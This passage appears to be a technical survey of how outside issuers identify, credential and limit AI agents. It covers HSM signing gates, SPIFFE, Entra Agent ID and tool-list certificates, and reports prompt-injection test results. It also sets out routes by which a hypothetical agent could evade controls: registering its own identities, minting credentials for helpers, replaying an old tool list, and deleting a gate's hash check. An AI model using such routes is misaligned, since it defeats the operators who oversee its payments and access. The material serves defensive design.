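OASIS notes that a PKCS#11 "device" may be just a program on a server. An issuer that receives a public key with a certificate request cannot tell from the key whether the matching private key is in a chip or a text file. The agent could generate a key pair in its own memory, keep a copy, and claim that the private key is in hardware.

Key attestation is signed evidence of where a key came from and how a device protects it. The manufacturer puts an attestation key into each device and certifies it. When the device generates a new key pair, it uses the attestation key to sign a statement that includes the new public key and describes how the private key is protected. The issuer checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's root, that the public key matches the one in the request, and that the device generated the private key internally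 and will not export it. In Ganesan's design, the statement also includes a random number that the service has just supplied, so an applicant cannot reuse an old statement.

The essay *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* gives the YubiKey, a small USB security key, as an example. Each YubiKey contains its own certificate-issuing key, which cannot leave the chip, and produces a fresh attestation certificate on request for any stored key. If an attacker breaks one YubiKey, the others remain trustworthy. Attestation is less uniform across larger devices such as hardware security modules (HSMs). Amazon's and Google's HSM services both use Marvell hardware, but their attestation formats differ, so an issuer needs software that can read both.

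The device must have generated the key itself, because a key that is now "unextractable" may have been imported from a file that somebody kept. The issuer must also check whose device it is. An agent with a company payment card could open an account at another cloud provider, generate a key in a genuine HSM there, and present a valid attestation. Nobody could copy that key, but the agent would control the login, and the company could not disable the key at the provider. The issuer therefore needs a list of the company's own devices and accounts. Key attestation also does not identify the software requesting signatures, so checking that requires a different kind of attestation.

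### The confused deputy

The DigiNotar intrusion showed that an attacker who controls what reaches an HSM does not need to copy its keys to misuse them. In computer science, a program with legitimate authority that someone else manages to misuse is called a confused deputy.

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

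Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already having it.

A signing device is in the same position as the compiler. It can sign anything, and it cannot tell whether a request in a valid session came from the company's instructions or from a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models make this problem worse. According to the article, a classical confused deputy can be repaired, but a language model is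 "inherently confusable" because it handles instructions and data as one stream of text. The article therefore recommends using ordinary, predictable code outside the model to limit what the system can do.

Self-modification can also cause improper signatures without an attacker. If the agent's latest rewrite has a bug that submits an invoice twice under two order numbers, the device receives both orders through the proper session and signs both, so the company pays twice. Strictly speaking, this is not a confused deputy problem, because nobody has tricked the deputy.

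### A gate in front of the keystore

Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, built a gate of this kind and attacked it. The agent reaches the keystore through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each signing request must pass five layers.

- Identity: only agents and keystores that the operator has registered in advance can open a session.
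- Session: an encrypted token ties the session to the agent's identity, a spending limit on signatures, an expiry time and the exact wording of the user's request, all fixed before the agent reads any outside material.
- Fixed rules: ordinary code checks the permitted tools, the remaining number of signatures, whether the document matches one approved in advance, and whether the session has taken in outside content.
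- Semantic filter: a second language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. It sees the file's name, its size and part of its hash, but never the contents. Doubtful requests go to a person.
- Hardware: the keystore signs through PKCS#11 and returns only the signature.

The document check in the third layer provides most of the protection. Before the agent starts, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed and registers it through a function that the agent cannot call. If the agent later submits anything else, the hashes differ and the gate refuses within a millisecond. Like one of Hardy's capabilities, the hash limits the deputy to one object. The check doesn't depend on what the agent believes or intends, so it works however persuasive the injected text was.

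For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacks, such as substituting a different contract or printing out a private key. They hid the attack instructions in documents using a template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Three models each ran all 12 combinations four times with the gate and four times without it, for a total of 144 runs in each condition. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow every instruction they encountered, so that any protection would come from the gate and not from the models' own caution. A second set of tests put the malicious instructions in the agent's tool descriptions.

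| Attack | Protection | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in documents | All five layers, hash registered | 18.1% of 144 | 0% of 144 |
| Instructions in tool descriptions | Hash registered | 63% of 27 | 0% of 27 |
| Instructions in tool descriptions | No hash, human approval required | 93% of 60 | 0% of 60 |
| Substitute file with an unrelated name | Semantic filter alone | 90% of 60 | 0% of 60 |
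| Substitute file with a plausible name | Semantic filter alone | 75% of 60 | 73% of 60 |

The 18.1% represents 26 successful attacks. Eight of them stole a private key from an ordinary file, which the agent could read in the unprotected version of that test. The other 18, out of 108 runs, got the keystore to sign something it should not have, even though the agent never had the key. Moving keys into a keystore would have prevented only the eight thefts.

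The last two rows differ only in the name of the substituted file. The user had asked for a signature on contract.txt. The filter caught the attack every time it substituted appendix_b.txt, but blocked none of the 60 trials that used contract_v2_final_approved.txt. In those trials, the attack failed only when the agent did not carry it out. The filter also gave no protection when the user's request named no document. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that nothing should depend on the filter, but keep it because it can stop clumsy attacks before they reach a person.

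Without a registered hash, the gate sends every request that the filter has not blocked to a human. The 0% in the third row comes from timeouts, because nobody was there to answer and the gate counts a timeout as a refusal. In the corresponding test with a harmless task, the test software approved the request automatically. The results show that requests reliably stop at this point, but not whether a person would tell good requests from bad ones.

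None of the 144 attack runs succeeded, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to 2.6%. This matters less for substituted documents than it would for a filter, because a different document produces a different hash however many times an attacker tries. An attack is more likely to succeed through an error in the gate's code or an unguarded route to the key. Sambrook and Sovio warn of one such route. If standard tools on the same computer can reach the key directly, a shell command can get a signature without going through the first four layers. They also ran the attacks against SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM and has no physical protection. Their functional tests passed on a real TPM as well, and they reasonably expect the gate to make the same decisions there, but they did not run the attacks on it.

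The gate allowed all 20 harmless tasks that the models attempted. The TPM was slow, though, taking about a third of a second per signature even without the filter. When 20 agents used it at once, 67 of 100 requests failed because sessions expired while the chip worked through the queue. These limits would hardly affect a purchasing agent that pays a few dozen invoices a day.

For that agent, the harder problem is registering the hash in time. Staff can do this if they approve a list of orders each morning. If the agent reads the invoices and decides what to pay, the document does not exist beforehand, so a person must be involved in every payment. Sambrook and Sovio suggest a compromise in which the operator commits to an amount and a recipient before the agent sees the invoice. That would suit a company that issues purchase orders before it receives invoices.

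The gate is a Python program, and the agent must not be able to change it. Sambrook and Sovio assume a sound operating system and an agent that can only call the tools it has been given. An agent that also maintains the gate's repository could remove the hash comparison during a routine clean-up, and the keystore would keep signing.

### Approval that the other side can check

In the Huawei prototype, the payment service receives only an ordinary signature and cannot check whether the gate worked properly. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design published in November 2026, would let the service do so. It borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that let people log in to websites without a password. Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser tells the device which site requested the login, so a user fooled by a fake site still cannot log in to it. But passkeys need a human gesture each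 time, so an agent working alone cannot use them.

In the design, a separate program holds a different hardware key for each service the agent uses. The software that runs the agent, not the language model, supplies the service's address from the live connection. A person then uses their own passkey to sign a mandate that names the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. The purchasing agent's mandate might allow payments to known suppliers and require approval for new ones.

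When the agent tries to pay a new supplier, the approver's phone shows that payment, and the approver's passkey signs it. The signature covers a single request, so the agent cannot reuse it. The payment service verifies the agent's signature, the mandate and the approval before it acts. Malicious code that took over the agent's computer therefore could not pay a new supplier on its own, whereas in the prototype it would only need to bypass the gate. Routine payments have weaker protection because, as Ganesan accepts, an injected instruction can still misuse whatever the mandate allows. The hardware also cannot identify which program on a laptop is requesting a signature, so the design relies on a software check, which an administrator could defeat.

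Services would have to adopt the scheme before it could work. Ganesan has not built a full version, reports no measurements, and supports the security claims with informal argument. The next step is a first implementation using a TPM on Linux and the Secure Enclave on Apple computers. Zou and colleagues also leave benchmarks to later papers. HSMs, TPMs and PKCS#11 have been in commercial use for decades, and the registered hash has withstood a small set of attacks. But the human approval that both designs fall back on is untested. Ganesan calls for user studies of whether people read approval prompts carefully, and the Huawei prototype does not limit how many it sends.

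## How an outside issuer identifies a system and grants it a credential

Before certifying a key, an issuer has to know which program is requesting the certificate. Proof of possession doesn't identify the program, because any program can generate a key and prove possession of it. The usual method has been to give each program a password or token at installation, which it later presents to the issuer. But anyone who copies this secret can impersonate the program, and an agent that can read its own configuration file can give the secret to any helper it starts. Software attestation removes the need for a secret. Something outside the program, usually the operating system or the cloud provider, reports what is running and where, and the issuer uses that report to decide whether to certify the key.

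SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used open standard for identifying programs and issuing them credentials. It gives each program a name such as spiffe://company.example/purchasing. Here, "company.example" is the trust domain, which covers everything under one issuer, and "purchasing" identifies the program. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a competing identity scheme for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. *AI Identity* (2026) adds the payments company Block, which combines SPIFFE with OAuth, a standard for access tokens.

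### From registration to certificate

SPIRE consists of a server, which keeps the issuer's signing key and the list of programs that may have an identity, and a small program on every machine called the node agent. The node agent, which involves no AI, passes requests to the server and returns the results. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process for a machine rented from Amazon's cloud, AWS. For the purchasing agent, the process would go as follows.

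1. Registration: an administrator writes an entry on the SPIRE server with the agent's SPIFFE name, one or more selectors, and a parent. Selectors are properties that the program must have, such as running under Unix user number 1000. The parent specifies the machines on which it may run.
2. Attestation of the machine: the node agent obtains an identity document for its machine from AWS and sends it to the SPIRE server, which checks it with AWS. Outside the cloud, a key in a TPM or a single-use token can serve instead. The server then gives the node agent a certificate of its own.
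3. Preparation: the node agent downloads the entries for its machine, generates a key pair for each, has the server sign the certificates, and stores them.
4. Attestation of the process: the purchasing agent connects to a local socket and asks for its identity. The node agent asks the operating system which process is calling and what its properties are, then compares the answers with the selectors.
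5. Issue: if they match, the node agent returns the certificate, the private key and the trust domain's root certificates.
6. Use: the purchasing agent opens an encrypted connection to the payment service, and each side presents its certificate and proves that it has the private key. The payment service checks the chain up to the root and reads the SPIFFE name.

| Step | What the purchasing agent supplies | What it cannot influence | Lasting keys generated |
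|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing | The entry | The issuer's signing key, on the SPIRE server |
| Attestation of the machine | Nothing | What AWS reports about the machine | The node agent's own key, in the node agent |
| Preparation | Nothing | Which entries the server sends | The purchasing agent's key, in the node agent |
| Attestation of the process | A connection to the socket | The process and account that the operating system reports | None |
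| Issue | Nothing | The name and expiry date in the certificate | None |
| Use | Proof that it has the private key | The payment service's list of roots | None |

For the process check, SPIFFE forbids the local service from requiring a password or any other direct authentication, and the service must identify the caller without the caller's active participation. This suits a self-modifying system well. Rewriting itself gives the purchasing agent no new way to misstate its name, because the check doesn't rely on the agent to supply it.

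However, the purchasing agent can copy its private key, because SPIFFE's specification requires the local service to deliver it unencrypted. Of the four rights over keys, SPIRE withholds the right to have a new key certified, and it relies on short lifetimes to limit the harm from copying. It also departs from NIST's advice that the owner of a signing key should generate it, since the node agent has held the same key. A company that wants to prevent copying as well could register a separate signing program under its own account and let the purchasing agent send it requests.

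SPIFFE also has a token format for services that cannot use certificates. The ordinary version is a bearer token addressed to one named recipient. A newer version binds the token to a key, but SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* still classes it as "incubating". Even with the newer version, the issuer may give the same token and key to several instances of a program on one machine, so a verifier cannot rely on the credential to tell two copies of the purchasing agent apart.

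All this assumes that the purchasing agent does not help administer the machines it runs on, which is doubtful for an agent that deploys its own new versions. Suppose the company runs it on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers (packages that hold a program and its files). SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* mentions that administrators on Kubernetes commonly add entries by running a command inside the SPIRE server's container. An agent with permission to run commands in that container could register any identity it chose.

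SPIRE often identifies a program on Kubernetes by its service account, which the deployment file specifies. Anyone allowed to start containers in a namespace, a subdivision of the cluster, can normally run them under any service account in it. An AI agent with this permission could therefore start a helper under a payroll program's account and receive that program's certificate, even if the issuer works as designed. A company can prevent this by giving the agent a namespace that contains no other accounts, or by having someone else apply the deployment files that the agent writes.

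*AIP* acknowledges that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than its own scheme for fixed infrastructure, but argues that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for agents that exist only briefly. The delay matters little for a registered program, because its certificate is ready before the program requests it. A helper that the agent creates while working has to wait until somebody writes a registration entry for it. Node agents check for new entries every five seconds by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, so most of the wait is for the person or program that approves the entry. A company that wants to know about every helper would have to accept a similar wait under any scheme.

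### Turning identity into permission

The payment service has now confirmed that the purchasing agent is calling, but it must still check whether the agent may pay anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the first check authentication and the second authorization, and points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, links the two checks. A program sends an exchange service a token that proves an identity, and receives a different token for one recipient and a stated purpose.

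Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that June on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. A user called Alice asks an agent named summarizer-tech to work on a document. She logs in through Keycloak, an open-source login server, and gets a token that names only her. A proxy called AuthBridge intercepts her request on its way to the service that runs the agents, and exchanges her token at Keycloak for one that names both her and summarizer-tech. The agent service then forwards the new token to the document service.

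The two services connect using SPIFFE certificates that last an hour. The certificate identifies the calling service, and the token identifies the agent and the person it is acting for. The document service then queries a separate policy engine, which allows only what both Alice and the agent may do. Someone who steals only the token cannot connect, because the connection also needs a certificate. Keycloak signs the tokens, so a compromised agent service cannot forge one.

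The agent service's code takes no part in the exchange. Kagenti's *AuthBridge*, the documentation of the open-source project behind the proxy, describes a version in which the proxy's container holds the secret used to log in to Keycloak and runs the program that fetches the SPIFFE certificate. This keeps both the secret and the certificate away from the agent only if the agent's own container cannot reach the node agent's socket. Kubernetes assigns a service account to a whole group of containers that run together, so a check on the service account would not distinguish the agent from its proxy.

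Red Hat's engineers then needed to reach services that don't accept their tokens, such as Amazon's S3 storage. *The last mile* (2026) describes their solution, a gateway that keeps the master credentials and gives the agent temporary AWS credentials, valid for 15 minutes in the demonstration. If Alice and the agent may both read engineering and finance files, the credentials cover those two folders. When Carol, who may read only personnel files, uses the same agent, the gateway finds no overlap and refuses before it contacts AWS. AWS enforces the limits on every request, which the article presents as a safeguard against bugs in the gateway. The safeguard is partial because the gateway writes the policy, and a bug that made the policy too broad could expose everything the gateway's own AWS role covers.

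Similarly, an exchange service could accept the purchasing agent's certificate and return a token valid only for the payment service. The company could then stop payments by changing one rule, while the agent kept its identity for other work. The agent could not gain permissions by deploying itself under a name that implies broader access. In Red Hat's policy engine, for example, an agent called summarizer-everything can do nothing until somebody writes a rule for it.

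The names in the demonstration identify jobs rather than programs. Red Hat deployed the same container image several times under different names, such as summarizer-hr and summarizer-tech. The SPIFFE certificates belong to the services, not to the individual agents. Red Hat does not offer the arrangement as a supported product, and some of the components, including Kagenti, are still under development.

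### Agents without credentials of their own

Microsoft's Entra ID is the directory where its cloud customers keep their accounts. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft has labelled a preview, extends the directory to AI agents. An agent identity has a name, permissions and usually a human sponsor, but no password, key or certificate of its own. The credential belongs to a template called a blueprint, from which a company can create many agent identities of the same kind.

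Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes the two exchanges that let an agent act. In the first, the blueprint uses its credential to obtain a token that names one agent identity and can only be exchanged for another token. In the second, that token is exchanged for an access token for the target service, issued in the agent identity's name.

This helps outside control because the agent identity has no key to copy, and nobody can quietly attach a second credential to it the way the SolarWinds attackers did with their victims' applications. The security company Semperis notes that disabling the blueprint also disables every identity created from it. With SPIRE, the agent holds a key it can copy but has no built-in way to create another identity. In Entra, outside control depends on where the blueprint's credential is kept.

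Whoever has that credential can also create new identities. Compass Security, a firm that tested the service in 2026, found this permission in every token it obtained for the blueprint's account, even when the administration portal showed no such grant. Red Canary, another security company, also found it assigned by default. Semperis tried to revoke the permission and could not. Microsoft grants it by design, and its documentation states that every blueprint's account receives the permission automatically and may also update and delete the identities it creates. A program might create an identity while it is running, for example when a user presses a button. Each blueprint can have up to 250 identities in each customer's directory.

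If the purchasing agent gained access to its blueprint's credential, it would therefore regain the power to issue credentials, which the design had taken away. It could create an identity for its freight helper and obtain tokens for it without anyone's approval. The new identity could also inherit permissions from the blueprint's account. Compass found that inherited permissions do not show when an administrator inspects the identity itself, so the new identity would look harmless.

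Unlike an untracked key, such an identity appears in the directory. Red Canary found that the logs tie its actions to the parent blueprint, and the company can shut it off by disabling the blueprint. That would fail if the agent had used its permissions to plant a credential elsewhere. Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra blocked only 97. One of the permissions it allowed was for modifying ordinary applications, including adding credentials to them. A credential added that way would not depend on the blueprint, so it should survive the blueprint's removal, much as the second key K2 survived the revocation of K0.

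Compass also demonstrated a full takeover, starting from the account of a blueprint's owner, who is allowed to add credentials. It added a new secret to the blueprint, used it to log in as an agent identity with permission to assign administrative roles, and gave the owner's account the global administrator role, the most powerful in the directory. The test gave the agent identity an unusually dangerous permission. But an owner can be a program as well as a person, so a company should not make an agent the owner of its own blueprint.

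The agent may not need to steal a credential to use the blueprint's powers. Microsoft recommends that the blueprint authenticate with a managed identity, a form of machine attestation in which Azure, Microsoft's cloud, issues tokens to code based on the machine or service it runs on, so nobody has to store a secret. This protects well against theft, but other code on the same virtual machine can generally request the same token. If the purchasing agent runs there, it has the blueprint's powers from the start. The company would do better to perform both exchanges in a separate service on another machine and pass the agent only the final access token.

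### A rewritten program in the same container

Suppose the administrator registers the purchasing agent on Monday as the program that runs under user 1000. On Tuesday the agent rewrites the code that chooses suppliers and restarts. The operating system reports user 1000, the node agent hands over the certificate, and the payment service accepts it. Every part of the system worked correctly, but it identified only the account, so the certificate went to a program that had changed since somebody reviewed it.

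*AI Identity* lists the properties that SPIRE can check, including the user ID, the Kubernetes service account and the container image. These properties differ greatly in how much a system can rewrite itself and still pass the check.

| What the issuer checks | Where the check is available | Changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| User or group account | Standard in SPIRE on Unix | Any change to the program |
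| Namespace and service account | SPIRE on Kubernetes | Any change, even a different container image |
| Name of the container image | Tools that read Docker's records | A new image published under the old name |
| Digest of the container image | An option in SPIRE | Files edited after the container started |
| Hash of the program file | An option in SPIRE on Unix | Edits to scripts that the program file runs |

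In a project described in Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), Red Hat engineer Roy Belio first built agents around a command-line tool called Goose, with 325 lines of connecting code. He then switched to another framework, BeeAI, and needed only 40 lines. SPIFFE names in this setup consist of a namespace and a service account, so a Goose agent and its BeeAI replacement would have had the same name if they had used the same account, despite having almost no code in common.

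The digest is a hash of the whole image, so it is much more specific than the name, which can stay the same when someone publishes new contents under it. For this reason, *Docker Workload Attestor*, from SPIRL, a company that sells SPIFFE software, recommends the digest where a policy needs a fixed identity. But the digest describes the image from which the container started, so it does not change if the agent edits a file inside the running container.

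Checking the hash of the program file leaves a different gap, because the hash may not cover the AI agent's own code. According to *Agent plugin*, part of SPIRE's documentation, the node agent can compare a Unix program's SHA-256 hash with the registered value, although this is off by default. Many AI agents are written in Python, and for these the operating system normally reports the Python interpreter as the program file. Such an AI agent could rewrite every line of its own code without changing the hash. To read the program file, the node agent must also run either as the administrator or under the same account as the program it checks. Only the administrator account is suitable for checking a self-modifying AI agent, because a program can often interfere with other processes under its own account.

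Under SPIFFE, programs are supposed to keep their connection to the node agent open, and renewed certificates arrive over that connection without further proof from the program. The specification does not call for re-examining the program at each renewal, so an AI agent that loads new code without dropping the connection might not be checked again.

### What the issuer would have to measure

To identify a program version, the issuer would need to measure everything that determines the agent's behavior: its model, its own code, its tools, its prompts and configuration, and its runtime environment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly argues that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, because confirming which workload is running is not enough. Adding those details to a certificate would not help if the agent reported them itself.

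*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates such a check. Just before an agent runs, a monitor compares its model, approved tools and system prompt hash with values recorded at set-up, and blocks the agent if any differ. The monitor identifies tools by module and function name, so a function rewritten under its old name would probably pass. The simulation does not measure program files, containers or the host machine, and it computes its hashes in the same process without signing them. *ATI* argues that signing them would add nothing in the simulation, because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That reasoning would not hold for an agent that can edit the monitor.

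*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model. It proposes running the agent in a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the rest of the computer and which can prove to an outsider what it contains. The processor's own key would sign a measurement of the model's weights and the software that runs the agent. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) would also bind the measurement to the token from the exchange, so that a compromised host could not reuse the token outside the measured environment. Both are proposals, and a measurement taken at start-up would miss anything the agent rewrites later.

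A company can close much of that gap without special hardware by making the agent's program files read-only while it runs. The agent would propose each change to its own code, and an outside build service would produce a new image with a new digest. The digest would then identify the code that the container supplies, and a restart under a new digest would fail until somebody updated the registration. This slows down an agent that rewrites itself several times a week, and it does not cover code that the agent writes and executes during a task, which coding agents do routinely.

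Models that run at an outside provider are harder to measure. If the purchasing agent calls its model over the internet, the company has only the model's name and the provider's assurance that the weights are unchanged. The provider would have to supply its own signed measurements.

Memory is even harder to check because it is supposed to change. A hash that included the agent's memory would change after every invoice, so an issuer that required a match would refuse the agent a credential after the first invoice. If the hash left memory out, the issuer would miss lasting changes in behaviour like the one in Tallam's experiment. The company could reload an approved copy of the memory at every restart, but the agent would then forget which suppliers it had dealt with since the copy was made.

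## Limiting what a credential permits and which version may use it

An issuer that cannot measure everything about an agent can still limit what the agent's credential allows. It writes the limits into the credential before signing, so the agent cannot alter them without invalidating the signature. The limits only take effect if a program outside the agent reads them and refuses requests that exceed them.

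### A credential for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company wants the purchasing agent to pay suppliers no more than 100 units a day. The credential below would express that limit. The budget, delegation depth and expiry follow the token format in *AIP*, and the rate limit and tool hash come from Zhou.

| Limit | What the credential contains | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Key binding | The fingerprint of the agent's public key | The payment service, by requiring a fresh signature from the matching private key |
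| Audience | The payment service only | Every other service, by refusing a credential addressed elsewhere |
| Action | Pay a supplier on the approved list | The payment service, by comparing each order with the list |
| Amount | 60 units per payment, 100 units per day | The payment service, which must keep a running total |
| Rate | Five payments per hour | The payment service or a gateway in front of it, which must count requests |
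| Delegation depth | 0, so the agent may not issue credentials to helpers | The payment service, by refusing any credential the agent has signed |
| Approved tools | A hash of the agent's tool list | A program that can see which tools the agent has |
| Expiry | One hour after issue | The payment service, by its own clock |

The payment service can check the action and the size of a single payment from the order alone. To check the daily total and the hourly rate, it also needs a record of earlier orders. It has to count these orders by agent name, because a total kept per credential would return to zero every hour when the agent received a new one. Two payment services with separate counts would each let the agent spend 100 units.

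Without a running total, an agent that learned to split invoices could settle a bill for 150 units in three payments of 50. Surapani and colleagues call limits on the combined effect of permitted actions "aggregation bounds". After reviewing 89 sources, they list these bounds among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

The delegation limit also works only if the verifier enforces it. The agent can still generate a key pair for a helper and sign a credential for it. The payment service will reject that credential if it checks the depth field, but older software may not support the field. In standard certificates, the issuer can mark an added field as critical, which requires any verifier that doesn't recognise the field to reject the whole certificate.

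### Binding a certificate to a list of tools

Most of these limits apply to the request, but the tool hash limits which version of the agent may make it. Zhou proposed this in March 2026 as the capability-bound certificate, an extension of the standard certificate format. The certificate contains the agent's public key, identifies the agent's model, and commits to the agent's complete set of tools.

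Each tool has an entry listing its identifier, version, source code hash and permissions. The issuer puts the entries into a fixed order and format and computes a single SHA-256 hash of them, called H_cert. When the agent later requests access, the same calculation on its current tools gives H(t), and the agent gets access only if H(t) = H_cert. Because each entry includes a hash of the tool's code, replacing that code changes H(t) even if the tool's identifier and version stay the same.

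The verifier makes four checks and refuses at the first failure.

1. Chain: the certificate must lead back to a trusted root through valid signatures, and its trust constraints must stay within those of the certificate above it.
2. Tools: the hash of the current tool list must equal the certified hash.
3. Sensitivity: the agent's certificate must cover the sensitivity tier of what it is requesting. Zhou uses four tiers and reserves the most sensitive for people.
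4. Revocation: the issuer must not have revoked the certificate.

Suppose the company certifies the purchasing agent on Monday with three tools, for reading invoices, paying suppliers and running tests. The hash of this tool list begins 7c1e. On Tuesday the agent installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace to compare prices, and the hash of its list now begins b94a. At the next payment, the first check succeeds because the certificate has not changed. The second check fails because the hashes differ, so the agent cannot pay. The browser still works, since the scheme blocks the agent's access to payments and not the new tool.

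The agent can regain access if the company approves the browser and issues a new certificate, as Zhou intends, or if the agent uninstalls the browser, so that its tool list hashes to 7c1e again. Zhou states as a formal property that access stays denied from the moment the list changes, but the algorithm checks only the current list and keeps no record of earlier mismatches. The agent could therefore install the browser, read a page containing hidden instructions, uninstall it and pass the next check with those instructions still in its memory. To prevent this, the company would have to monitor the tool list continuously and suspend the certificate at the first mismatch.

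### Timings and attack tests

Zhou timed the checks on an Apple M2 computer. Hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds, and verifying a chain took 66 microseconds with two signatures and 164 with five. With a log entry for each call, the total was roughly 0.6 milliseconds. A typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so a verifier can repeat the checks at every request with little added delay.

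The larger burden is deciding whether to approve each change to the list. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes under 100 microseconds. That figure leaves out the reviewer's time. Zhou also suggests letting a certificate accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. This would reduce the number of reviews, but it would let the tool's code change without one.

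For the main attack test, Zhou built a research assistant from five agents running on Claude models and attacked it in seven ways. The system detected all seven attacks. The certificate checks caught five: an added tool, a tool with altered code, a model other than the certified one, a helper without a valid certificate, and a chain of delegation that was too long. The log exposed a tampered record, and rerunning the model exposed a falsified output. An ordinary OAuth login and standard activity traces detected none of the seven. Zhou's system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which covered 630 tool calls.

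Zhou, who works at Genupixel Technology, designed the scheme, chose the attacks and ran all the tests. Zhou built the scheme to catch these attacks, so the comparison with OAuth mainly shows that OAuth has a different purpose. Nine more attacks ran only as automated unit tests, which Zhou describes as checks of the algorithm's correctness, not its resistance to real attackers. No attack involved an agent submitting a false tool list.

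### Who computes the current hash?

In Zhou's algorithm, the current tool list is an input. If the agent supplies it, the agent can keep Monday's list, install the browser on Tuesday and submit Monday's list again, and the hash will still match. The same thing would happen without ill intent if a rewrite stored the list at start-up to save time.

The problem is explicit in a second version of the scheme, meant for companies that don't want to reveal their tools to each other. The agent computes the current hash itself and sends a zero-knowledge proof that it matches, without disclosing the list of tools. But the proof shows only that the agent knows a list with the right hash, and an agent that has since added ten tools still knows the original list.

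The check therefore needs a program outside the agent to compile the list of tools. Zhou's demonstration includes a 520-line Python gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocked all five attacks tried on it. A gateway can build the list from the tools it connects, so the agent cannot reach an unlisted tool through it. The gateway cannot detect a tool that the agent writes and runs inside its own process, although a check on the agent's container image would cover code present at the start.

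Coding agents raise a harder problem, because their approved tools usually include one for running commands. Zhou acknowledges that the certificate can record this ability but not what code the agent will later run. With a command line, the purchasing agent could fetch web pages on Tuesday without installing a browser, and its hash would still begin 7c1e. The company therefore also has to restrict the network connections such an agent's code can open. Tools with secret source code leave another gap. Their hash covers only the name, version and interface description, so the supplier can change how the tool works without changing the hash.

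### What the hash leaves out

Zhou deliberately excludes memory from the hash. Tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while the conversations, preferences and memories that determine which of those actions the agent chooses change constantly. The hash therefore does not capture lasting shifts in behaviour like the one in Tallam's experiment.

The certificate also has no field for the agent's system prompt or control code. If the purchasing agent rewrites the code that chooses suppliers, the hash stays the same unless that code is one of the listed tools. For a self-modifying system, this is probably a larger omission than memory, since code is much easier to measure.

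The certificate names the model, and Zhou proposes a way to test whether that model is the one running. The verifier reruns recorded inputs on the certified model and compares the outputs character by character. Across nine models from seven providers, two runs of the same model matched in 54% of character positions on average, while runs of different models matched in 11%. The test could help a company whose model runs at an outside provider and who would otherwise have to trust the provider about which model is running.

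If a substituted model passes n such tests, we can be 99% confident that it diverges on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar inputs, or about 9% for 50 tests. A model that misbehaved only on invoices from one supplier could diverge on far fewer inputs than that. The test also suits some models better than others. Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs matched each other in 99% of positions, but Kimi K2.5's matched in only 17%, so a verifier using this measure alone would often reject honest outputs from Kimi.

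### Should agents issue narrower credentials?

The example credential sets the delegation depth to 0, so the freight helper must get its credential from the company. Many designers would let the agent issue the helper's credential, provided it permits no more than the agent's own. They call this narrowing "attenuation".

Macaroons are bearer tokens whose permissions can be narrowed, or attenuated, without contacting the issuer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes them as the origin of attenuation in credentials, and *Vouchsafe* (2026) traces the mechanism to nested HMACs, which are short tags that only someone with a particular secret can compute.

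1. The payment service has a secret k. It issues a token with an identifier and the tag t0 = HMAC(k, identifier).
2. The agent adds the restriction "freight invoices only" and computes t1 = HMAC(t0, restriction). It gives the helper the identifier, the restriction and t1, but not t0.
3. The helper can add further restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove the first one, because it would need t0.
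4. The payment service recomputes the tags from k. It accepts the token if the last tag matches and the order satisfies every restriction.

*AIP* objects that every service able to verify a macaroon needs the secret key k and could therefore forge one. *AIP* instead builds on Biscuit, a token format with public-key signatures, in which each delegation adds a signed block of 340 to 380 bytes. A block that would widen the permissions fails verification. In *AIP*'s own tests, verification took less than a millisecond even after five delegations, and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

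Zhou's certificates also allow delegation, through what he calls a trust propagation tree. People and organisations are at the top, and agents may certify other agents but never a person or an organisation. A sub-agent's sensitivity tier and request rate may not exceed its parent's, its permitted models must be among its parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller. But Zhou's definition does not compare tool lists, so the purchasing agent that lost access by installing a browser could certify a helper that has one, and the helper would pass all four checks. A verifier can prevent this by also requiring every tool on the helper's list to appear on the parent's.

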